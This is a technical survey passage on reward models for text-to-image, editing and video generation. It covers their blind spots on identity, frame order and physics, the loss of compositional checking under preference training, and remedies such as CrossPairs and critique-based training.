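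Plain embeddings beat RefVNLI in some categories. CLIP scored 87.7 on people, slightly above RefVNLI, and DINO did slightly better than RefVNLI on animals. For objects, RefVNLI scored 85.7, compared with 76.4 for CLIP and 77.3 for DINO. The embeddings failed most clearly on pictures with two reference subjects, where CLIP scored 52.6 and DINO 50.0, the level of guessing. RefVNLI scored only 62.7 on these pictures. It is also less reliable when the reference and the new picture differ in style, or when the prompt deliberately changes the subject's colour or shape.

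### Identity, style and logic

A set of pictures can also need a common style or a logical order. Ping, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PaCo-RL*, trained a reward model to score both of these as well as consistent identity. In their examples, a dentist should have the same face in every scene, the chalk lettering should match across a café's menus, and each stage of a drawing should add to the previous one. Whole-image similarity is especially unsuitable for the drawing because it would favour four copies of the same stage.

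Their generator produced 2,832 grids of four pictures from 708 prompts. They recombined pictures from different grids for the same prompt into 33,984 ranking tasks, each with one reference and four candidates. Six annotators ranked the candidates by consistency, about 5,664 tasks each, so only one person ranked each task.

Ping and colleagues then converted the rankings into pairs labelled consistent or inconsistent, and fine-tuned a VLM to answer "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer. The score is the probability of "Yes". For an output of n tokens, in which y₀ is the answer and the rest is the explanation, the loss is

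L = −[ α · log p(y₀) + (1 − α)/(n − 1) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ) ]

With α set to 0.1 and 90 tokens of explanation, the answer has a weight of 0.1 and each of the other tokens has a weight of 0.01. This keeps the answer's weight from shrinking as the explanation gets longer. Since the answer comes first, the reward model doesn't have to generate the explanation when it scores a picture.

The fine-tuned VLM had an accuracy of 44.9% on 3,136 held-out ranking tasks. Before fine-tuning, the same VLM had an accuracy of 34.4%, which was worse than the 39.4% for CLIP's image similarity. The fine-tuned model's Spearman correlation with the human rankings was only 0.29. Ping and colleagues chose the held-out tasks at random from the recombined pictures, so many of the same pictures probably appeared in training.

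Training FLUX.1-dev with this reward improved sets of images more clearly. Gemma 3, a VLM unrelated to the reward model, scored the sets 0.84 for identity and 0.86 for logic, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 for AutoT2IS, the best earlier open system. AutoT2IS works differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Comparing pictures two at a time also has a limit that better training can't remove. Suppose three pictures show parts of the same straight shelf. One has a mug to the left of a kettle, another has the kettle to the left of a jar, and the third has the jar to the left of the mug. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. A scorer that only averages pairwise judgments would give this impossible set a perfect score.

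### Frames in the wrong order

With video, averaging the scores of separate frames removes all information about time. If f(xₜ) is the score of frame t, the average

(1/T) · Σₜ f(xₜ)

stays the same when the frames play backwards or in random order. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, describe a generated video in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. As the flame touches the water, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it. Every frame looks realistic, but the sequence is impossible.

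Comparing frames with a correct video doesn't fully solve the problem. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on SSIM by repainting the static scene, even if an object that passed behind something never reappears.

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether video reward models detect when parts of a video are out of order. They cut each of 1,000 generated videos into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place. Both versions contain the same frames, but a reward model should score the original higher. People chose the original in all 45 pairs sampled.

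| Reward model or judge | Same frames, wrong order (% correct) | Video from a weaker generator (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1 | 82.6 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| PickScore | 45.0 | 89.6 |

PickScore, which was built for single images, was the best of the eleven models at recognising the weaker generator's video but did no better than guessing on order. Six of the nine reward models scored 50% or less on order. Some of the lowest scores are partly due to ties, which counted as wrong.

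Giving the models more frames mostly didn't help. Going from four frames to the most each model accepts raised accuracy on order by an average of 1.5 points. VideoReward improved to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points. Having too few frames therefore doesn't fully explain the models' errors on order.

Existing benchmarks had not exposed this weakness. Across the nine reward models, the correlation between accuracy on order and results on five earlier benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.37. In GenAI-Bench, one of the five, the names of the two generators alone predicted 74.1% of the human preferences, so a reward model can do well there by recognising the better generator.

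*Order Matters* (2026) reports a similar weakness in VLM judges, which fell to near chance when judging the order of image sequences. Models with around 30 billion parameters failed in the same ways as models with 7 billion. In *Video-HOCA* (2026), which asks VLMs about physical anomalies in videos, one large model did worse on the reasoning tasks when it received only the middle frame, but shuffling its 16 frames made little difference on two of the four tasks. Many anomalies can apparently be detected from a set of frames without knowing their exact order.

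Li and colleagues also used altered videos for training, which requires no human labels because the original is always the preferred version. They further trained VideoReward, which had learned from human preferences, on 160,000 pairs of original and altered videos, with changes to order, smoothness, prompt details and image quality. Its accuracy on VBench-2.0, a separate benchmark, rose from 56.3% to 63.5%. That benchmark covers much more than order, so the gain doesn't show how much the training improved the model's handling of order.

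### Does a realistic video obey physics?

Motamed and colleagues addressed this question with Physics-IQ, a set of real experiments such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed 66 scenarios twice from each of three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, and must produce the next five seconds.

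The main measures compare where things move. If A is the set of pixels that change in the real video and B is the set that changes in the generated one, the overlap is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A second version compares the sets frame by frame to test timing, and a third also takes into account how much each place moves. The final score combines these with pixel error. Because real events vary, even two recordings of the same experiment overlap by only 0.68 on the first measure, so Motamed and colleagues scale the result so that a repeat of the experiment scores 100.

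The best of eight models scored 29.5 on physics. To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked which was generated. OpenAI's Sora was the most realistic model, with Gemini correctly identifying its videos only 55.6% of the time, but it had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.249).

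This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which violates the instructions but is physically possible.

The physics scores also have problems. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the 198 recordings used as targets and found unclear prompts for 69 of them and irrelevant movement in 59. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but only the brush rotated. After they corrected the prompts, recordings and scoring formula, the ranking of six newer models had a Kendall's τ of only 0.46 with the original ranking, as four of the 15 pairs of models changed places. They didn't repeat the comparison with realism, but their audit makes any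 conclusion from the original ranking less certain.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures physical quantities instead of comparing each video with a recording. Specialised networks estimate each object's position, size and speed, and a program checks whether the values obey laws such as the conservation of momentum. The benchmark has 600 scenes. These are the scores, out of 100, for videos made from text.

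| Generator | Fits the prompt | Visual quality | Behaviour and causes | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 83.3 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 22.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 43.7 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 39.0 | 18.7 |

Visual quality is a poor guide to the last two columns, with a correlation of 0.08 with behaviour and 0.32 with mechanics. MiniMax H3 has the lowest visual quality but comes second on both. Fit to the prompt is a better guide to mechanics, with a correlation of 0.81, although six models are too few for a precise estimate. The low scores for mechanics are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues set the thresholds for each quantity by hand. The gap between 92.2 and 30.0 therefore depends partly on how strict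 those thresholds are.

*PhysQ2QBench* (2026) observes that a falling ball can look convincing while accelerating at the wrong rate. Its numerical tests use ratios, which don't require knowing the scale of the scene. For example, a ball dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land, whether the heights are in centimetres or metres. In 77.2% of MiniMax H3's videos and 73.7% of Seedance 2.5's, objects in the same scene responded more similarly than the relevant law predicts, which in this example would mean that the higher ball took less than twice as long to land. Each ball's fall could look right on its own, so a scorer has to compare them.

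People can see many other violations. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), which covers 12,718 videos from five generators, people found physical glitches in 83.3% of the videos with an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of those with a first-person viewpoint. The benchmark includes 10,990 expert-written explanations of when and why something went wrong, which could be used to train reward models to detect when such errors occur.

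## Why do reward models trained on human preferences lose the ability to check composition?

Preference pairs don't record why people chose the winner, so when the winner is both prettier and closer to the prompt, a reward model can learn to predict the choice from looks alone. In November 2026, Su and colleagues found that training a capable VLM on preference pairs makes it better at predicting what people like, but worse at judging attribute binding and positions.

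### Four preference models

Their tests include four reward models that learned from human choices.

| Reward model | Starting network | Comparisons collected | Instructions to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | Rate fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank |
| PickScore | CLIP | over 500,000 | Click the picture they personally prefer |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | Rank by personal appeal, fit to the prompt and image quality |
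| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | Choose by aesthetics, fit to the prompt and coherence |

To build *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained annotators to rank four to nine pictures per prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes the web app that supplied PickScore's data. The app's users generated pictures for their own purposes and picked the ones they liked.

HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single number, which lets it allow for doubtful labels. In tests by Ma and colleagues, adding the spread raised accuracy on HPSv3's own test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%. A version that started from CLIP reached only 63.5%, so most of HPSv3's advantage comes from the VLM.

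Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on the better picture only 65.3% of the time, so an accuracy of about 66% on ImageReward's test pairs is roughly what one person would achieve.

### One picture and two prompts

A preference test normally compares two pictures for one prompt. Su and colleagues instead fix the picture x and compare a true prompt c_w with a false one c_l:

P(c_w beats c_l) = σ( r(x, c_w) − r(x, c_l) )

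The reward model is right if it gives the true prompt the higher score, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both scores are for the same picture, so the picture's beauty can't determine the result.

They made these pairs from eight existing tests, including Winoground, SugarCrepe and What'sUp. CVBench, a set of visual questions, supplied tests of spatial relations and counting. For VLMs without preference training, they used the probability of "Yes" as the score, much as VQAScore does. The table gives the percentage correct, and its first column shows accuracy on ImageReward's human choices.

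| Model | Human choices | Winoground | SugarCrepe swaps | What'sUp | CVBench counting | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
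| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 89.4 |

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 score close to chance on Winoground, What'sUp and counting tests. This is weak evidence about the effect of preference training, since the three models started from CLIP or BLIP, and CLIP already scored close to chance on the same tests because it treats a caption like a bag of words.

HPSv3 is more informative because it started from a VLM. It predicts human choices about 10 points better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but does more than 16 points worse on Winoground and almost 24 points worse on SugarCrepe's swaps. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B, and the code released by MizzenAI (2025) also builds on Qwen2-VL. Some of the gap on Winoground and SugarCrepe may therefore come from improvements between the two Qwen versions rather than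 damage from preference training.

Su and colleagues avoid this problem in their own training runs. They trained a Qwen3 VLM with 2 billion parameters on ImageReward's pairs alone. Its accuracy on human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average on the eight tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The average for SmolVLM2, a different VLM of similar size, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. The loss does occur, at least in small models, but is about half as large as the comparison with HPSv3 suggests.

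### How looks can win

Su and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the reward into two parts. Let a(x) be the average of r(x, c) over many prompts c. This image-only part captures whatever raises a picture's score regardless of the prompt, such as sharpness or pleasant lighting. The remainder, m(x, c) = r(x, c) − a(x), depends on how well the picture fits the particular prompt. For an ordinary preference pair, the gap between the scores is

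r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) = [ a(x_w) − a(x_l) ] + [ m(x_w, c) − m(x_l, c) ]

A reward model can lower the Bradley–Terry loss by widening the score gap between the preferred picture and the rejected one, whether the gap comes from composition or from general appearance. For example, if the prompt asks for white mugs and a black kettle, the preferred picture may have the right colours and better lighting, while the rejected one has the colours swapped. If the lighting alone puts the preferred picture two points ahead, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training widens the gap, is 0.12, compared with 0.5 if the scores were equal. Learning which object should be white would therefore reduce the loss only a little. If people chose the better-lit picture even though its colours were wrong, training could teach the model to favour the wrong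 colours.

When two prompts share one picture, the image-only part cancels:

r(x, c_w) − r(x, c_l) = [ a(x) + m(x, c_w) ] − [ a(x) + m(x, c_l) ] = m(x, c_w) − m(x, c_l)

Better lighting can't lower this loss, so the model has to tell the prompts apart. But it could do this without using the picture, by rejecting false prompts that sound odd, like those in ARO. This would raise its accuracy on some fixed-picture tests, but it wouldn't help best-of-n selection, where every candidate has the same prompt. Winoground's paired captions avoid this wording bias.

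Results on two test sets support the idea that looks decide many human choices. Ma and colleagues tested a predictor of visual appeal that never receives the prompt. On HPSv2's test pairs, it predicted 76.8% of the choices, compared with 65.1% for CLIP, which does receive the prompt. Xu and colleagues found a smaller lead over CLIP on ImageReward's pairs, 57.4% to 54.8%.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, more directly measured the part of the score that depends only on the image. They edited 40 attributes of 100 face photographs, one attribute at a time, and scored every result with the caption "a photo of a face". All the pictures fit this caption, so differences in score mostly reflect how the pictures look. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64),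 HPSv3 (0.52) and HPSv2.1 (0.68), an update of HPSv2. The correlation for ImageReward was only 0.30.

ImageReward's instructions to annotators put the least weight on personal taste, which may explain the difference. In a study of 47 people by Mannering and colleagues, participants tended to rank the more attractive of two real faces higher even when asked to judge image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Clearer instructions would therefore probably reduce the problem without removing it.

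Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard. Its developers still add separate rewards for including the requested content and leaving out unwanted additions.

### Repairs that failed or cost too much

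Su and colleagues tried three ways to protect the small Qwen3 model during preference training. Their ordinary version retrains the last nine layers of the language model and adds an output layer that computes the score.

One way to preserve visual understanding is to restrict how much the network can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA, where B and A are thin matrices with an inner dimension of 2 or 8, so far fewer numbers can change. LoRA preserved slightly more visual understanding, but it lowered accuracy in predicting human choices and left the model far below its starting level on the visual tests. Retraining only four layers gave a similar result. The damage was greater early in training than later, so training for too long doesn't fully explain it.

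Weight merging averages the original weights φ₀ with the trained weights φ₁:

φ = (1 − λ) · φ₀ + λ · φ₁

Accuracy on human choices was highest without merging (λ = 1). Visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two models' scores, especially at small λ. This may be partly because Su and colleagues kept the trained model's output layer, which had not learned to work with the merged weights.

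The third method applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the VLM's probability of "Yes" for each picture, without adding an output layer. Visual understanding stayed close to its original level, but accuracy on human choices was about 2 points lower than with the ordinary method. The formula may be partly responsible for the lower accuracy. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the loss can't fall below 0.31 even when the model assigns a probability of 1 to the preferred picture and 0 to the other. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities would remove that limit.

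Su and colleagues consider the method a weak candidate because of those 2 points, but that seems a small drawback for a reward model whose main job is to check prompts. The result doesn't show whether the ordinary method erases visual knowledge or just stops using it. Both methods retrain the same layers on the same pairs, yet the one that keeps the "Yes" output loses much less. The network may still encode counts and positions that the new output layer mostly doesn't use, much as CLIP's encoders record pairings that barely affect their cosine similarity. Linear probes on the trained network could test this.

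### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues succeeded by adding CrossPairs to the training data. In each pair, one picture has a true and a false prompt. They made the pairs from existing visual question sets, so they needed no new pictures or annotators.

| Source | Pairs | How the false prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA, counting | 10,318 | The count is off by one |
| SpatialSense, positions | 9,712 | The relation is reversed, such as left for right |
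| CLEVR, coloured shapes | 8,750 | Two objects exchange attributes |
| VSR, positions | 6,664 | The relation is reversed |
| ColorSwap, generated pictures | 2,000 | Two objects exchange colours |

These 37,444 pairs make up 24% of the training data. The other 76% are ImageReward's ordinary preference pairs, and training applies the same loss to both kinds.

The idea has precedents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, also trained a reward model to identify a picture's original prompt among altered ones, such as "red dog" among dogs of other colours. With N prompts c₁, …, c_N and a constant T, the probability of choosing prompt i is

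exp( r(x, cᵢ) / T ) / Σⱼ exp( r(x, cⱼ) / T )

With two prompts and T = 1, this is the formula for CrossPairs. Lee and colleagues found that it helped their reward model with new pictures and prompts. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) added 70,000 pairs with similar but wrong prompts or pictures. Su and colleagues show that such pairs can undo most of the damage that preference training does to a VLM. These are their results for the small Qwen3 model, in percent correct.

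| Test | Before training | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe swaps | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| What'sUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CVBench relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| CVBench counting | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

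Adding CrossPairs didn't lower accuracy on human choices, and the visual average returned almost to its starting level. Large gains in counting offset the losses on Winoground, where about half of the original drop remains, and on CVBench's relations, where the model did even worse than with preference pairs alone. For SmolVLM2, the average recovered from 69.4% to 73.6%, still below its original 76.1%. Both models have about 2 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the same mixture would suit a model the size of HPSv3.

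The pairing accounts for only part of the benefit. When Su and colleagues turned the same visual data into ordinary questions with written answers, they got a little over half of the improvement, with an average of 82.2% and a score of 65.2% on human choices.

The false prompts are also synthetic, and most of the visual tests contain the same kinds of error as those prompts. MJ-Bench is a better check because people labelled which of two generated pictures fits a prompt better. CrossPairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench from 62.4% to 68.0%. It gained about 9 points on counting and 7 on actions, though none of the false prompts target either.

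However, *HPSv3++* (2026), a paper on a successor model, reports that HPSv3 scores 69.0% on the same part of MJ-Bench. HPSv3 is larger and the two papers may have run the test differently, but it evidently ranks pictures about as well despite its poor results with one picture and two prompts. The fixed-picture tests are useful for diagnosing a weakness, but they don't measure how well a reward model ranks pictures, which is its job.

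### Selecting pictures and training generators

Su and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each GenEval prompt and had each reward model choose one. With SD-Turbo as the generator, the CrossPairs model chose a correct picture 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the next best, HPSv3. With FLUX.1-Schnell, CrossPairs chose a correct picture 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the next best, plain CLIP.

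These gains of 2.1 and 2.4 points each amount to about a dozen of GenEval's 553 prompts. The average gain of 4.0% reported in the abstract appears to be the margin over the average rival rather than the best one. The same reward model without CrossPairs was only marginally worse at selection, and for some combinations of generator and batch size it was no worse.

Su and colleagues estimated the noise by repeatedly drawing smaller batches from the same 50 pictures. The lead exceeded two standard deviations once batches reached 16 pictures with SD-Turbo and 30 with FLUX.1-Schnell. This method underestimates the uncertainty because the draws share pictures, and it gives no estimate for the full batch of 50. GenEval's drift adds error that can be much larger than 2 points. GenEval also uses CLIP to judge colours, which may have helped CLIP reach second place.

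The difference was much larger in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, so the training didn't include GenEval's templates. GenEval accuracy reached 61.5% after 50 iterations with the CrossPairs model as the reward. When they used the version that lacked CrossPairs, accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with CrossPairs and didn't improve without them.

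One likely reason for the contrast is that selection is limited to pictures the generator already produces, while training can keep moving the generator towards whatever the reward scores highly. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline in *Arena-T2I Hard* when they trained the same Stable Diffusion model with HPSv3 as the only reward. After 1,000 steps, the model's HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, but its score on a checklist of the prompt's requirements had fallen by about 14%.

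The 61.5% is less impressive as an absolute result because Su and colleagues deliberately made the starting pictures poor. They used only 10 denoising steps and turned off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture. In the tests of SpatialReward, the same generator scored 67% before any training, so some of the improvement may only replace what the usual settings would have provided.

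Su and colleagues also tested the trained Stable Diffusion model on T2I-CompBench, which uses other automatic judges. The CrossPairs version had the highest average over colours, positions and counts. It led most clearly on positions and counts, and was about level with the best rivals on colours. The automatic score for visual appeal was 6.42 both with and without CrossPairs. None of these tests covers implicit constraints, and the false prompts in CrossPairs don't teach them either.

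### Separate labels for looks and prompt-following

Another way to keep looks from deciding the label is to ask annotators about prompt-following and aesthetic quality separately. *HPSv3++* did this for pairs of pictures and had about 212,000 labels after filtering. Both pictures in a pair came from the same generator, Qwen-Image, so they probably looked more alike than pictures from different generators would.

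HPSv3 was right on 73.3% of the new prompt-following labels, and HPSv3++ on 88.1%. Separating prompt-following labels from aesthetic ones can explain only part of this gain. HPSv3 scored 67.4% when it started from the newer Qwen3-VL, and training on both kinds of label raised that to 79.8%. The remaining 8 points came from a later stage that used only aesthetic labels and unlabelled pictures.

The test may also be easier than one that uses unfiltered human labels. Its developers removed a label when both HPSv3 and a VLM disagreed with it, which would have discarded some correct labels on pairs that are hard for automatic judges.

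## Should a reward model reason in words before it scores?

A written critique can give the reason that a preference pair leaves out, for example that an editor turned a kettle red but left its reflection black. Some developers train a reward model on critiques but still have it output only a number. Others have the reward model write a new critique of every picture it scores.

### Fast scores and written checks

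A discriminative reward model, such as HPSv3 or SpatialScore, outputs its score directly in one pass through the network. Training on preference pairs improves the ranking itself, but it can also make the model rely on surface cues and weaken its visual reasoning.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before or while it gives a score. It can check the mugs, then the kettle, then the reflection, and use what it has already written at each step. But it generates one token at a time, so a 300-token critique takes about 300 forward passes instead of one. It is also harder to fit to human preferences, because language training teaches a model to reproduce a given text, and people who compare pictures rarely write a critique it could learn from.

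Scores written as text also tend to be coarse. *Think Before You Score* reports that when the VLM Qwen3.5-9B rated pictures one at a time, it gave both pictures the same score in 56.6% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a collection of human preferences. Showing a VLM both pictures together forces a choice, but the choice can depend on their order. On MMRB2's editing pairs, reversing the order changed which picture Qwen3.5-9B chose 54.7% of the time.

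### Learning from critiques without writing them

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, combine the two approaches in a reward model for image editing, JRM. It starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives the source picture, the edited picture and the instruction, followed by a special token. A small output layer turns the network's activations at that token into two scores, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality. During training, a language layer on the same network also learns to write a critique of the edit. The loss is

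L = (1 − α) · L_rank + α · L_LM, with α = 0.7

L_rank is the ranking loss from HPSv3. L_LM is the usual language-model loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens of the critique. The two losses differ in size, so the 0.7 doesn't mean that critiques matter more than twice as much as rankings.

The training data are 200,000 preference samples collected for EditReward, an earlier discriminative reward model for editing. GPT-5 wrote the critiques. It received the pictures, the instruction and the edit's existing score, from 1 to 4, and had to justify that score. For "change the cat to a dog and make the grass blue", it would draw a box around the dog and another around the grass, discuss each, and then comment on the whole picture.

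If a critique mentions that the kettle's reflection is still black, the network can predict those words better by encoding the reflection's colour. The scoring layer is built on the same network, so it can use that information, though nothing guarantees that it will. JRM doesn't need the language layer after training. It scores a picture without writing any text and takes as much computation as any discriminative model of its size.

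The table shows how often each model agreed with human preferences on two benchmarks of edited pictures, in percent.

| Reward model | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 61.9 |
| EditReward | 79.2 | 65.7 |
| JRM | 85.1 | 69.3 |

JRM's lead over GPT-5 depends partly on the test format. GPT-5 scored 61.9% when it rated each picture separately, a format where ties are common. *Think Before You Score* lists GPT-5 at 73.8% on MMRB2's editing pairs, higher than JRM's score, but there GPT-5 apparently saw both pictures together.

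There are also two benchmarks named EditReward-Bench, and their scores aren't comparable. The GPT figures in the table match those for the larger one, which comes from EditScore, a generative reward model for editing. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 84.1% on that benchmark, almost the same as JRM. The smaller one comes from EditReward.

EditReward started from an older VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Yang and colleagues trained JRM from the same VLM, JRM still scored 83.7% and 68.4%, so the newer VLM explains only a small part of JRM's lead over EditReward.

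### Captions, shuffled critiques and critiques without scores

Yang and colleagues also trained the same network on the same preferences with other kinds of text. The last two columns show how much the image editor OmniGen2 improved on two editing benchmarks after reinforcement learning with each reward.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
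| None, rankings only | 79.2 | 65.2 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Short captions | 82.3 | 67.1 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Critiques of other samples | 68.3 | 59.2 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Critiques written without the score | 84.0 | 68.2 | – | – |
| Critiques written with the score | 85.1 | 69.3 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

Neutral captions, which describe the edit without judging it, gave about half the accuracy gain that critiques did. The rest may come from the judgments in the critiques, but the captions were also shorter, so the network had less text to learn from.

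Critiques written without the human score still gave 81% of the gain on EditReward-Bench and 73% on MMRB2 (fourth row), so repeating that score in words is unlikely to be the main reason critiques help.

The reward model performed much worse when the critiques were shuffled among the samples than when it had no text, so it isn't true that any extra text helps. The result doesn't show that correct critiques teach the network to reason, because text about the wrong picture would also disrupt a network that was only learning to recognise objects.

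When GPT-4.1 supplied the reward, the gains were +0.45 and +0.26, smaller than JRM's +1.00 and +0.50, but those figures come from EditScore's developers, who trained OmniGen2 in their own setup. In Yang and colleagues' setup, even the model trained on shuffled critiques produced a gain of +0.49 on GEdit-Bench, so the comparison is weak evidence that JRM is a better reward than GPT-4.1.

The fairer comparison is with the first row, where critiques add 0.18 on GEdit-Bench and 0.27 on ImgEdit-Bench. Three repeat runs with JRM gave average gains of 0.95 and 0.48 (standard deviations 0.06 and 0.04), so the effect is probably real. Training with JRM improved a stronger editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, by only 0.12 and 0.08.

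### Is there evidence that JRM captures implicit logic?

Yang and colleagues say that joint training encourages the network to represent implicit logical constraints and consistency between regions. As evidence that the representation changed, they report its effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the activations use:

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. If the activations varied equally along four directions and along no others, the effective rank would be 4. The effective rank was 46.86 for the ranking-only model and 91.77 for JRM.

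A higher rank means that the activations vary in more ways, but the extra variation could reflect texture or style as easily as logic. Training on captions, which contain no judgments, also raised the rank, to a reported 78.67. That figure may be too high, since the entropy listed beside it corresponds to a rank of about 60.

Preference accuracy doesn't measure logic alone either. People may reject an edit because of a blurred face or an impossible shadow, and the metric counts both equally. EditReward-Bench scores consistency separately, which is closer to the claim, but Yang and colleagues leave that score blank for JRM.

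JRM may have learned some implicit constraints, but neither the paper nor its appendices measure them separately. The scoring instructions mention shadows, reflections and perspective, but the paper doesn't report separate results for any of these. The example outputs from the trained editing models mostly involve explicit requests, such as changing the text "500" to "250".

### Giving the answer before the reasons

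Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, also train on written reasons that the reward model doesn't need to write when scoring. Their VLM receives a reference picture x₁, a new picture x₂, the prompt c and a list i of criteria. The reward is the probability that it says the new picture is better:

r = P( "yes" | x₁, x₂, c, i )

A larger VLM wrote the reasons used in training. They come before the yes or no in some examples and after it in others. During reinforcement learning, RewardDance puts the yes or no first, as PaCo-RL does for sets of pictures, so the reward is available from the first word, before the model has written any reasons.

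People checked whether images generated from 240 prompts contained the requested elements. The image generator Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 before reinforcement learning, 74.9 after training with a 1-billion-parameter RewardDance model, and 84.8 after training with a 26-billion-parameter one. Adding written reasons to the reward model's training data raised the score from 81.6 to 83.6, which supports JRM's finding that critiques can help even when the reward model doesn't write them while scoring.

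RewardDance avoids the extra computation of writing, but its largest version has 26 billion parameters, and each prompt needs good reference pictures. Wu and colleagues generated up to 16 candidates per prompt and compared them in pairs to find the best ones. Using the two worst as references lowered the final score from 83.6 to 80.6.

### Deciding what to check for each picture

Other reward models write before they decide, and two of them also choose their own criteria. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes UnifiedReward-Flex, which compares two pictures or videos. For pictures, it always considers fit to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics, but it chooses the detailed criteria under each heading and can add new headings. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it added "Narrative & Interaction"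 to check that the picture shows the healing and not just the two characters. It then names a winner under each heading and an overall winner.

UnifiedReward-Flex learned this format from 90,000 comparisons written by GPT-5.2. It matched human choices on 69.2% of MMRB2's text-to-image pairs. UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons at length with fixed criteria, matched them on 66.0%, and HPSv3 did so on 58.5%.

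The Thinking Reward Model from *Think Before You Score* rates one picture at a time. For a generated picture, it typically writes 8 to 14 checks, marks each 0 or 1, summarises the results and gives a score from 0 to 10. Human experts and a teacher model produced its roughly 48,000 training examples. On the same MMRB2 task, the model was right 67.9% of the time when it gave the two pictures different scores. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 63.9%.

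Writing the criteria down doesn't determine how to combine them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a prompt asks for a woman pouring water while the camera stays still. For the still camera, UnifiedReward-Flex gave 1 point to a video with a moving camera and 9 to the other video. It still rated the moving-camera video a better match for the prompt, mainly because the water looked more realistic. A user who needed a static shot would have to reject that video.

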